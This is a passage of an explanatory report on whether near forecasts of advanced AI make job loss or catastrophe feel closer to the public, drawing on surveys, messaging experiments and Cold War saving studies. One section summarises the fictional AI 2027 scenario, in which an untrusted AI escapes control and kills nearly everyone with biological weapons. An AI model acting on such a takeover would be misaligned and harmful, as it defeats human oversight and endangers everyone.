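The participants' own estimates also fit this explanation. By most accounts, those who read "2026" hardly moved their estimates earlier, though they should have moved them much earlier if they had believed the text. Menon and Zhang described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn".

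But Americans did not find early dates absurd in general. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), US adults expected AGI within two years and human-level AI within five. Someone could expect "human-level AI" soon without expecting it to do a nurse's job, since the phrase may suggest a very clever chatbot. So people may have believed that the technology would arrive by the early date, but not that it would cause layoffs by then.

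The 2030 text gives some reason to doubt the credibility explanation. If the 2026 text failed to raise worry significantly only because readers found it implausible, the 2030 text should have done better, perhaps nearly as well as the 2060 text, because six years is a far less startling forecast than two. But the 2030 text did not significantly raise worry either. The study could easily have missed such a pattern with groups of this size, so the result does not refute the explanation.

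The 2060 result also seems strange. Someone who was 40 in 2024 will be 76 in 2060, and has little reason to fear for her job. According to ScienceBlog, the question was about worry over job loss within the next decade, so a reader who took the 2060 forecast literally should have felt reassured.

One possible explanation is that readers learned that experts expect AI to replace teachers and software engineers, but ignored the year they were given and worried according to their own sense of when it would happen. If so, readers given 2060 weren't frightened by the date itself and had no reason to dismiss the rest of the text, whereas 2026 may have sounded so unlikely that some readers stopped trusting the experts altogether. A short timeline would then increase worry among readers who believe it, because the harm seems nearer, but reduce worry among those who find it implausible and therefore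 distrust the whole warning.

Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. It would have helped a lot to ask participants, after they read the text, how likely the experts were to be right. If the 2026 forecast had worried only the people who found it plausible, disbelief would be a good explanation for the result. That still wouldn't prove it, because people who already fear AI are more likely to find an early date plausible. Researchers could address this by also randomly varying who makes the forecast, for example a company selling AI or a panel of independent scientists.

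### A weak text, or people who were worried already

Another possibility is that reading one text, once, is too little to change how near the future feels. Suppose Denise, the van driver who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2050s, had taken part in the study in 2024 with 2054 in mind, 30 years away, and had given the experts' date a tenth of the weight in her new estimate. She would then expect transformative AI in about 27 years if she had read the 2026 text, and in just under 31 if she had read the 2060 text.

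On the logarithmic curve described earlier, with a = 1, those two estimates have felt distances of 3.34 and 3.45, a gap of 0.11. If she believed each text completely, the distances would be 1.10 for 2026 and 3.61 for 2060, a gap more than twenty times as large. We would learn almost nothing about felt nearness from an experiment on people like Denise, because the date they read would barely change how near AI felt to them.

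This overlaps with disbelief, but a person might fully accept 2026, write it down as her estimate, and still feel that it has nothing to do with her, like the woman who believed the AI date and thought only about her mortgage. To detect this, Menon and Zhang would have needed to ask how close job loss felt, perhaps with the adjustable line psychologists use to measure how long a wait seems. Without such a question, we can't tell from their results whether the date never felt near or felt near but caused no worry.

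People's answers about automation may also depend little on dates. GovAI's *Trend across time*, which covers earlier survey research by Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports that Americans did not expect labour market disruption to increase with time. If people give much the same answer about the near future as about the distant future, telling them which one to think about is unlikely to change their answers much.

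The results count against another possible explanation, that people were already so worried that no text could worry them more. The pooled texts did raise concern, so there was room for it to rise.

A larger experiment from late 2024 had a similar result. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a made-up political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation. The control group was already pessimistic, with 66% expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanting politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement still raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points.

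However, people can think AI will cut jobs in general without worrying about their own. Battiston and colleagues also varied the tone of the statements rather than a date. Their experiment shows that opinions about AI and work can shift after a single reading, but not that changing the predicted year would shift them.

### From worry to policy

Even the pooled texts, which did raise concern, did not change people's views on policy. An earlier paper by Zhang had a similar result. It reported three experiments on workplace automation, and according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers or make them less hostile to globalization.

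Menon and Zhang detected no effect on support for policies, but this would probably have happened whether or not worry about AI and jobs leads people to demand more from government. The rise in concern was modest, and a modest rise in worry should produce an even smaller rise in policy support. Suppose the texts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of worry adds 0.3 standard deviations to support for a basic income. The texts would then raise support by 0.03 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang's pooled comparison would detect an effect that small about one time in ten, and a study with two equal groups would need more than 17,000 people in each to detect it reliably.

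*The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, provides stronger evidence that fear of automation affects politics. In a representative sample of the US workforce, they report that a higher perceived probability of losing one's own job to automation changes people's preferences for redistribution and their intentions to join a union. The important difference may be that they studied likelihood, which is another dimension of psychological distance. A worker who comes to think she will probably lose her job already believes the threat applies to her, while one who reads that AI might replace "nurses" in 2026 has to work out whether that includes her and whether it will really happen. Golin and Rauh also found that people who fear automation more are more inclined to retrain or change occupation, so some worried people may do that instead of looking to the government.

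Battiston and colleagues did get people to ask for more government intervention, by 6.7 points, or 0.14 standard deviations on the scale used above. With 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang would have detected an effect of that size about two times in three, so part of the difference between the studies could be luck. The wording probably matters too. The pessimistic statement warned of job losses but also ended with a politician's promise of policies to protect workers, so readers may have been responding to the offer of help as much as to the threat.

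People also often don't act on what they support in a survey. Battiston and colleagues let participants choose a petition about AI and automation on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but about 3% of the sample did.

### What carries over to catastrophe

The study was about jobs, but it is still relevant to AI catastrophe because, in one respect, a date should matter more for jobs than for extinction. If mass unemployment came in 2060 instead of 2026, most middle-aged workers would escape it because they would have retired. The same delay in extinction would spare far fewer of them and none of their children. If an earlier date hardly worries people when it determines whether they are harmed at all, there is less reason to expect it to worry them when they would be harmed either way.

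On the other hand, a near date for extinction could frighten people in a way that a near date for job loss doesn't, if they believed it. Most adults have known someone who lost a job and found another, so they may see job loss as a familiar misfortune that people get over, whether it comes in 2026 or 2060, while nobody would recover from extinction. But people would probably find a near date harder to believe for extinction than for job loss. A teacher who doubts that AI will take her job within two years is unlikely to believe that it will kill her by then.

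Antoniades and colleagues object more generally to experiments of this kind. They cite Menon and Zhang's study, including a 2024 manuscript titled "Messaging about different AI development timelines fails to change the public's policy preferences". They argue that when researchers prompt people to imagine losing their jobs to AI, the framing can heavily influence the answers, which may then be a poor guide to behaviour outside the survey. Their example is Andrew Yang, whose 2020 presidential campaign centred on technological unemployment and did not gain wide support.

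If surveys exaggerate the effect of messages, then a date that has no detectable effect in a survey, where people have just read it and have nothing else to think about, should be even less likely to have one among the distractions of ordinary life. But in ordinary life people may hear a forecast every week for two years, from politicians, colleagues and their own children. Menon and Zhang questioned each person only once, and they acknowledge that their survey cannot track how individuals' perceptions change.

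Since March 2024, many more Americans have also used AI at work, and their fears have become more specific. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that 35% to 40% of US workers were using it at the end of 2025. Workers in their survey put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it. People who give such an answer may be more willing to believe a two-year forecast than the 2024 participants were. Researchers repeating the experiment today would have to use 2028, 2032 and 2062 to keep the same waiting times.

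Two trials registered in 2026 study related questions. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people a short economics video in June. One version explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control group's video covers unrelated economic theory. Some participants also see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions. This prompt should help measure how much merely thinking about AI changes people's answers, which Menon and Zhang could not measure with their control group. But the trial does not vary how soon people expect AI to advance, and its registry entry lists no results.

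The other, Fossett's *Anticipating AI* (2026), is a trial of how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions to learn. The researchers began it in July 2025 and planned to continue until the end of September 2026. They have hidden the treatments and outcomes from the public registry to keep participants from finding out what the trial tests, and their February 2026 entry gives no results.

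## People who already expect advanced AI soon

Menon and Zhang's readers barely changed their estimates after reading an early date for advanced AI, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who already expect it soon. Before ChatGPT existed, many Americans expected very capable AI within about ten years. A much smaller group, mostly in and around AI research, has changed jobs, degrees and pension plans because of a short timeline. If expecting advanced AI soon is enough to make a catastrophe feel near, we would expect both groups to worry about one.

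### What Americans expected in 2018

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults when they expected "high-level machine intelligence". GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines this as machines that outperform today's typical person at almost every task that matters to the economy, including asking the subtle common-sense questions a travel agent asks.

The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined everyone's forecasts into a single curve, it reached 50% in 2026, then eight years away. The curve from a survey of AI researchers two years earlier, analysed in the same way, reached 50% in 2061, though that survey used a stricter definition.

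The same people rated AI near the bottom of a list of global risks, in both likelihood and impact. Zhang and Dafoe asked them about the likelihood and impact of various risks, and GovAI's *Appendix C* lists the averages for 15 of them. Harmful consequences of AI had an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Natural disasters had the highest, at 69%. On impact, AI averaged 2.29, and only failure to address climate change scored lower, at 2.25. Weapons of mass destruction scored highest, at 3.04.

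AI's exact position in that list means little. Each respondent rated only about five of the 15 risks, and 573 people rated AI, so the averages come from different groups. The lowest three impact scores are also within 0.08 of each other. "Harmful consequences of AI" is vague too, and a respondent who thought of a biased hiring program would sensibly give it a low impact, whatever she believed about extinction. Ratings of likelihood and impact also don't measure worry.

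Still, these answers give little sign that the public felt a catastrophe approaching. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, 34% expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. More than a quarter expected the effect to be good, and 18% didn't know. We can't tell from these totals whether the people who expected the technology earliest were also the most afraid.

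The survey also has a little evidence on distance in space. Respondents judged 11 of 13 problems with AI more likely to affect large numbers of people around the world than in the United States. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for autonomous weapons and 3.6 for AI whose values don't match people's. Part of this may be because the world has many more people who could be harmed, but the result fits the idea that people can expect a technology soon and still picture its dangers elsewhere.

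### Why surveys produce such different dates

It is also possible that many respondents didn't hold a short timeline. A median of 54% is close to 50%, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering had a median of exactly 50% for 2028. If many people answer 50% for whichever year comes first, a survey whose first date is ten years away will find that the public expects advanced AI in about ten years.

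The survey also suggests that people pay little attention to a date unless they can compare it with others. Each respondent was randomly given one time frame for job loss, and those given a near one expected about as much loss as those given a distant one. But each person forecast machine intelligence for three different years, and those forecasts rose steeply, from 54% to 88%. Anyone who sees the three years together will realise that the chance can't be lower for the later ones. The questions were about different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

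In 2023, Americans gave even shorter timelines in the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organization. Their median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The survey deliberately left all three terms undefined. Respondents' median date for AGI was three years earlier than for human-level AI, although many researchers use those two terms almost interchangeably. Metaculus forecasters, who had a written definition of AGI, expected it in August 2032, about nine years away at the time.

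The public's forecast date for AGI passed in 2025. Without a definition of AGI, nobody can say whether the forecast was wrong. A respondent could decide that AGI had arrived in the form of a better chatbot and that nothing terrible had happened.

The next wave of the survey took place in November and December 2024. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) repeat the earlier finding that Americans expect these systems within two to five years, but they mainly study how much the answers depend on where respondents are recruited. They put the same questions to 1,099 people from panels chosen to match the US population and 1,510 from Prolific, a website where many academics recruit participants. The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions, and the Prolific users saw less risk from AI.

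In the representative sample, 17% thought sentient AI already existed and another 38% weren't sure. A forecast of 2030 can't make such AI feel closer to someone who thinks it already exists. Only 29% of that sample said they had ever talked with a robot or AI, compared with 64% of the Prolific users, so many of the people forecasting superintelligence had little experience of the AI available at the time.

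*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey sent to a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024, which 1,026 people answered. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. The paper says respondents placed this more than 20 years away, but its table doesn't support that. Only 5.4% of all respondents chose "more than 20 years", about a fifth of those who expected it at all. The median answer among those who expected it was 11 to 15 years, and 13% of all respondents expected it within ten.

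The survey results therefore differ mainly on whether such AI will come at all, and question format explains much of the difference.

| Survey | What people forecast | How they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | Machines better than the typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks | A percentage chance for each of three years | Median of 54% by 2028 |
| Sentience Institute, US, 2023 | "AGI", with no definition | A number of years | Median of 2 years |
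| Fors Connolly and colleagues, Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | Will or will not happen, then a range of years | 28.4% "will"; 13% within 10 years |

Suppose a man thinks there is a 30% chance of such machines within ten years and a 45% chance that they will ever exist. In the 2018 American survey, his 30% would count towards a fairly short public timeline. In the Swedish survey, he would have to choose between "will" and "will not". He would choose "will not", because he thinks it slightly more likely than not that the machines will never exist, and the researchers would record his timeline as "never".

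It also matters that the question asked about *all* jobs. A person may expect AI to outdo her at most office tasks but never expect a robot to cut hair. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that AI researchers show the same effect. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, and of all occupations being fully automated by 2116. The two milestones sound almost the same, but the change of wording moved the date by 69 years. The Swedes were more willing to predict superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every job, although superintelligent machines could presumably do every job.

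Real differences between Americans and Swedes may also contribute, but these surveys can't isolate them. It is safer to assume that the public holds its timelines loosely and that its answers shift by decades depending on the question. If so, the American figures are a weak test of how a short timeline affects people, because many who gave one may never have thought about it before or after the interview.

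### Expecting the technology and expecting the upheaval

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding survey, avoids some of these problems. From October 2025 to February 2026, the researchers surveyed economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, who were paid to answer questions that took eight hours on average. The researchers described three versions of 2030 in some detail and asked how likely each was to be the closest match to reality, instead of asking about "AGI".

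In the slow version, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and self-driving taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid version, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days. On average, members of the public gave the slow version a 41% chance, the moderate one 41% and the rapid one 18%. They therefore gave a 59% chance, on average, that AI would make large advances within about five years.

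They expected the economy to grow much as before. Their median forecast was growth of 2.4% a year in the period to 2030, the same as the recent average, and 2.8% a year by 2050. Even when the researchers told them to assume the rapid version, their median forecast for the period to 2030 rose only to 3.5%. Over five years, growth of 2.4% a year makes an economy 13% larger, and 3.5% makes it 19% larger. Their forecasts therefore imply that a world in which machines outdo people at most things would be only about 5% richer than the one they already expected.

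The economists also expected nearly ordinary growth despite large advances in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, gives their reasons. Factories took decades to become more productive after electricity arrived, and offices were slow to benefit from computers. Power stations and data centres take years to build. Ageing populations and trade wars could offset some of the gains. These are good reasons to distinguish when a technology is invented from when its effects arrive, and a member of the public could reach the same conclusion by remembering how long her employer took to replace its booking system.

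The survey may have widened the gap between expected AI progress and expected growth. Its instructions reminded participants that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay the use of AI. It also showed them historical data, including average growth of 2.4%, which they could easily have reused as their forecast. The public sample came from an online recruitment platform and consisted of people willing to spend a working day on forecasts, so it may not represent the country's population.

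A median forecast of ordinary growth also doesn't rule out fear of catastrophe. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction by 2030 should still give a median forecast of about 2.4% growth, because a small chance of disaster barely changes the median. Some economists mentioned existential risk from AI, social collapse and war when they explained their forecasts.

Karger and colleagues asked participants for a middle forecast of growth and a low one, with only a 10% chance that growth would fall below it. For 2050, assuming rapid progress in AI by 2030, the typical member of the public gave a low forecast of 2.5% a year, slightly faster than growth today. If participants took the question literally, the typical one saw less than a 10% chance that such progress would lead to an economic collapse that was still under way in 2050, let alone extinction. Some may have left extinction out because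 it seemed out of place in a survey about growth.

Swedes also expected the benefits of AI sooner than its worst dangers. In Fors Connolly and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents expected major medical breakthroughs from AI within ten years, 28% a major increase in unemployment, and fewer than 10% a superintelligence beyond human control. So most people who think AI will change the world soon expect changes that include better cancer drugs and perhaps fewer jobs, but they don't expect a catastrophe by any particular date just because their timeline for AI is short.

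The Sentience Institute suggests that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI laws. That may be right for people who think the technology will be dangerous as soon as it arrives. Others could just as easily see an early date as a reason to let researchers continue without new laws.

### People who plan their lives around a short timeline

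Some people expect both the technology and the danger soon, and have made costly financial decisions because of it. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* reported that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong a similar reason, saying he expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on a pension, if people were still here at all.

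Others have left university. A 2025 *Forbes* article about students leaving Harvard and MIT described one who feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She left MIT and went to work for the Center for AI Safety.

For these people the danger seems close enough to change what they do, but we can't infer from this how close it feels from day to day. Julia Wise, who has worked for years in the effective altruism movement, where short timelines are common, wrote about this feeling in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She thought AI might transform the world while her children were young. Yet she mostly pictured them going to college and getting jobs, with better phones, and found the other possibilities hard to imagine.

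Wise had thought about the subject for years, took the forecasts seriously and was concerned enough to wonder whether she should bring up her children differently, but she still pictured an ordinary future. She is a real counterpart to the imagined woman who believes in the 2030 date but feels only her mortgage approaching. One honest account like this is enough to show that a person can believe an event is near without feeling that it is, but it can't show how often that happens.

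The other accounts also cannot show how common it is to give up a pension or a degree. Reporters look for striking cases and have little reason to write about a researcher with a four-year timeline who still pays into her pension every month. Finding out how many people behave like Soares would require surveying a whole group, such as the staff of every AI laboratory, including those who changed nothing.

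These people are also self-selected. A student who has feared intelligent machines since childhood is more likely to read about AI safety, make friends who share her fears and apply for a job in the field. There she will hear short timelines every day. By the time a journalist meets her, she expects advanced AI soon, has a strong sense of danger and works in the field, and it is difficult to tell which came first. If she gave up a degree for this work, she also has a reason to keep believing that the danger is close, because otherwise giving it up was a big mistake.

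Changing careers also requires some hope. A student who fears AI may leave university if she thinks she can help reduce the risk, but finish her degree if she thinks nothing will help. People can plan more easily for losing a job to AI, because there are other jobs to train for. Golin and Rauh's finding that people who fear automation are more inclined to retrain may therefore not apply to people who fear extinction.

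### What it means to stop saving

Saving looks like a better measure, because people who fear extinction should save less even if they don't believe they can prevent it. Money set aside for 2055 is wasted if nobody is alive to spend it. But simple arithmetic shows that all but the most frightened should save only slightly less.

Suppose a woman earns one unit of income during her career, must live on her savings in a retirement of the same length, and thinks there is a probability *p* that a catastrophe will kill her just before she retires. She consumes *c* now and saves the rest. If the satisfaction she gets from spending rises with its logarithm, she will choose *c* to maximize

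ln(*c*) + (1 − *p*) · ln(1 − *c*),

and the share of her income that she saves works out at

*s* = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*).

With no risk of catastrophe she saves 50%, far more than most people do, because in the model she has no state pension and a very long retirement. She saves 47% if *p* is 10%, 33% if it is 50%, and still 9% if it is 90%. A person has to be almost sure of the catastrophe before it makes sense to save nothing, and someone who sees a one-in-ten chance would save almost as much as someone who sees none, so a researcher could hardly tell them apart.

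People may also stop saving because they expect AI to make them rich. If machines produce everything in 2055, a pension may be as pointless as it would be after extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect either outcome have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Hendrycks mentioned both possibilities in his answer to Wong. Even a perfect record of who had stopped paying into a pension therefore wouldn't distinguish people who expect disaster from people who expect abundance.

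### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Economists looked for this kind of effect during the Cold War, when millions of people thought a nuclear war might kill them. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), Joel Slemrod found that the private saving rate in the postwar United States was lower when the Doomsday Clock stood closer to midnight. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets the clock closer to midnight when it judges the danger to be greater.

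The clock is a poor measure of public fear, though. It records the judgement of a small group of experts, and most savers probably didn't know what it was set to. By the mid-1980s it had moved only about a dozen times, while inflation, taxes, interest rates and the age of the population were also changing. With so few movements, almost anything that rose and fell over the same decades could produce the correlation.

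In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), Slemrod then compared about twenty rich countries, this time using public opinion surveys. He reported that the private saving rate was about four percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher.

This is a better measure of fear, but the effect is implausibly large. If the extra tenth of the population accounted for the whole difference and had average incomes, each of them would have to reduce their saving by about 40% of their income, and few people save that much to begin with. Some of the gap must come from other differences between the countries, such as their pension systems, or from a general pessimism about the future that affects both answers about war and decisions about money.

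In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993), Bruce Russett and Slemrod used survey answers from individual Americans at the end of the Cold War to link a reduced expectation of nuclear war to higher saving. Using individual answers avoids the problem of comparing whole countries, but people weren't randomly assigned to feel safer. Those who think the world is becoming less dangerous may also be more confident about their jobs and marriages, and that general optimism about their future could lead them to save more.

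All three studies concern how likely people thought a war was, and nobody had forecast a date for nuclear war. If fear of nuclear war did lead families in 1983 to save less, it did so without a predicted year. Workers in Golin and Rauh's study similarly responded to the probability of losing their jobs.

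## AI 2027 and tests of extinction messages

Most forecasts of advanced AI give a year but don't describe what will happen next. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that does so in detail, with dates. In one version AI kills almost everyone. An early date on its own had little effect in Menon and Zhang's experiment, but it might have more as part of a story.

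### A catastrophe told month by month

The story begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. It moves several months at a time until the end of 2026, then slows to about a chapter a month. By March 2027 OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has AI that programs better than any human, and by September its AI also outdoes human researchers. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the newest system can't be trusted. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company slows down and a small group of people keeps control. In the other, the company races against a Chinese rival, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

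Unlike an ordinary timeline, *AI 2027* gives dates for both the technology and the harm, about three years apart. Its first chapters are set in the months just after publication, so early readers could soon compare them with the news.

Most of the characters in AI 2027, though, are executives, researchers and government officials. The public appears mainly as protesters, workers who lose their jobs and percentages in polls. Denise, the van driver, expects to live through the years it describes, but she would find almost nobody like herself in it. The scenario may therefore reduce distance in time more than social distance.

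AI 2027 had a huge audience for a forecasting document. The AI 2027 team reported almost a million visitors to the website within the first few weeks, and US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. Even if every visitor had been a different American adult, fewer than one in 200 American adults would have visited. A national poll could hardly detect an effect on so few people, many of whom probably came because the subject already interested them.

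It is unclear how the scenario affected the people who did read it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it feels unrealistic to the public, but they didn't test this by showing it to anyone. The other message tests discussed below didn't show it to anyone either.

### When the date moves

*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out. By November 2025 he said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, because progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates earlier again.

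A reader who remembers only the title may take this as a failed prophecy, the kind of false alarm that Asayama and colleagues feared from climate deadlines. If near dates had so little effect in Menon and Zhang's experiment because people didn't believe them, a forecaster who has already changed the date gives the public another reason to doubt the next one.

Forecasters answer that anyone who never revises a forecast is ignoring evidence. Forecasts need some revision even without news, as an invented example shows. The middle column shows the probability a forecaster gives in early 2025 that AGI will first arrive in each period. The last column shows her probabilities at the start of 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived and she has learned nothing else.

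| AGI arrives | As seen in early 2025 | As seen in early 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 8% | – |
| 2027 | 20% | – |
| 2028 | 15% | 21% |
| 2029 | 10% | 14% |
| 2030 | 6% | 8% |
| 2031 | 6% | 8% |
| Later or never | 35% | 49% |

In 2025, a forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but she gives a 72% chance that 2027 will end without it. In 2028, with AGI still not here, she divides the probability of each remaining year by 0.72, and her median moves from 2029 to 2031. She made no mistake, but a newspaper could truthfully report that she had moved her AGI forecast back by two years.

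Kokotajlo and his colleagues revised their dates before 2027 began, so they were mostly responding to evidence about the speed of progress. They have moved the dates both earlier and later, which counts in their favour, since people who merely postpone a failed prediction only move it later.

This is a good defence of the forecasters, but it may not reassure the public. Revisions are also more noticeable when the date is close, because each year then makes a bigger difference to how far away the date feels. AI 2027 could have given a range of years, which would have been easier to defend later. But a month-by-month story needs specific dates, and those make the scenario both vivid and easy to call wrong.

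### Three reasons extinction messages might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues think dates are only part of the problem. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want governments to act on that risk, but they argue that campaigners should mostly talk to the public about something else because of three psychological barriers.

People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of it makes them defend their existing view of the world and reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect most people to dismiss a warning as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

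People also underestimate exponential growth. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it will be 512 times as great after three years. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same absolute gain every four months will predict only a tenfold increase. She will find a story like *AI 2027* absurd because she expects AI to improve far too slowly for it to happen.

The remaining barrier is that people engage less easily with information they can't connect to themselves. Most people have lost a job or know someone who has, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. People can compare it to films such as *The Terminator*, but Trippenbach and colleagues worry that the comparison makes the danger look like fiction.

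They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI, and some of their material is hard to reconcile with it. The AI stories that drew the most interest in their search data were about teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, so death alone doesn't drive an audience away. They could reply that reading about a stranger's death is different from contemplating one's own. The growth barrier also doesn't fit well with the Sentience Institute's survey, in which Americans expected AGI within two years. People who can't imagine fast progress should have given much later dates.

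Nuclear war is an awkward case too. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the 1983 television film *The Day After* as a success in changing public opinion, even though it was about the deaths of millions. They say nuclear war was less abstract because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. But few of the film's American viewers had lived in a bombed city. The film was set in and around Kansas City and, unlike *AI 2027*, followed ordinary families, which may have helped as much as the history did.

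### A contest between eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to see which subjects would move people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

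Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. The scores compare how often respondents chose a message as most and least compelling, so a message chosen equally often for both scores about zero.

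The paper's abstract overstates the result by ranking existential risk last in every demographic group. In the main text, it ranks last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each person saw 60 messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times, and a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who answered. The choice of messages matters more. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which was about zero without it. Three other sentences about extinction might likewise have scored higher or lower than the three tested.

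The method also measures only preference between messages. Someone who finds the extinction message frightening and the jobs message slightly more so will pick jobs every time, just as someone who finds extinction ridiculous would. Similarly, in a poll on the country's most important problem, a low rank doesn't mean that people aren't worried. To find out whether an extinction message raises concern, the researchers would have had to show it to some people and not to others, then ask both groups how worried they were.

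Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that it is hard to draw attention to long-term threats, but they compared different threats and did not vary the timing of any one threat. Extinction differs from unemployment in how likely it seems, how familiar it is, how many people it would affect and how far off it feels. Any of these differences could explain why extinction ranked last.

Two of the paper's four authors, Trippenbach and Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI. The foundation's five-country survey also supplies much of the paper's evidence. The result supports the strategy the paper recommends, so a replication by people who don't campaign on AI would be useful.

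*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a British randomized experiment that found much the same order. The research group Social Change Lab ran it in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, who read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act where environmental harms scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14. The post lists anger, concern for others and harm that arrives now rather than later among the things that moved people to act. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a data centre that is using up a town's water differs from extinction in almost every other way as well. For example, residents can stop the data centre by winning a vote at the local council.

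### What extinction headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did use a control group in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with a sentence or so of introduction. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's were about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

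The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, about 3% of the range. That rise was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

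So people didn't simply dismiss the message, as terror management theory might suggest they would. The effect was small, but the treatment was only five headlines, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants had already seen plenty of others about AI.

Present harms still scored higher than extinction after people had read about extinction. In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. The gap therefore came from likelihood. The question's wording may also explain part of the gap, because it asked how likely each outcome was "within the next ten years". Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 could give the same low answer as someone who expects none.

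Strangely, people rated the impact of an existential catastrophe about the same as that of bias or misinformation. The scale may explain this, since a participant who gave misinformation an eight out of ten could rate human extinction only two points higher. Or people may have answered without really picturing the catastrophe, in which case a warning could raise their estimates without making it feel any closer.

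In *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, its news release about the study, the University of Zurich describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks, but these questions were about capability, likelihood and impact, not worry.

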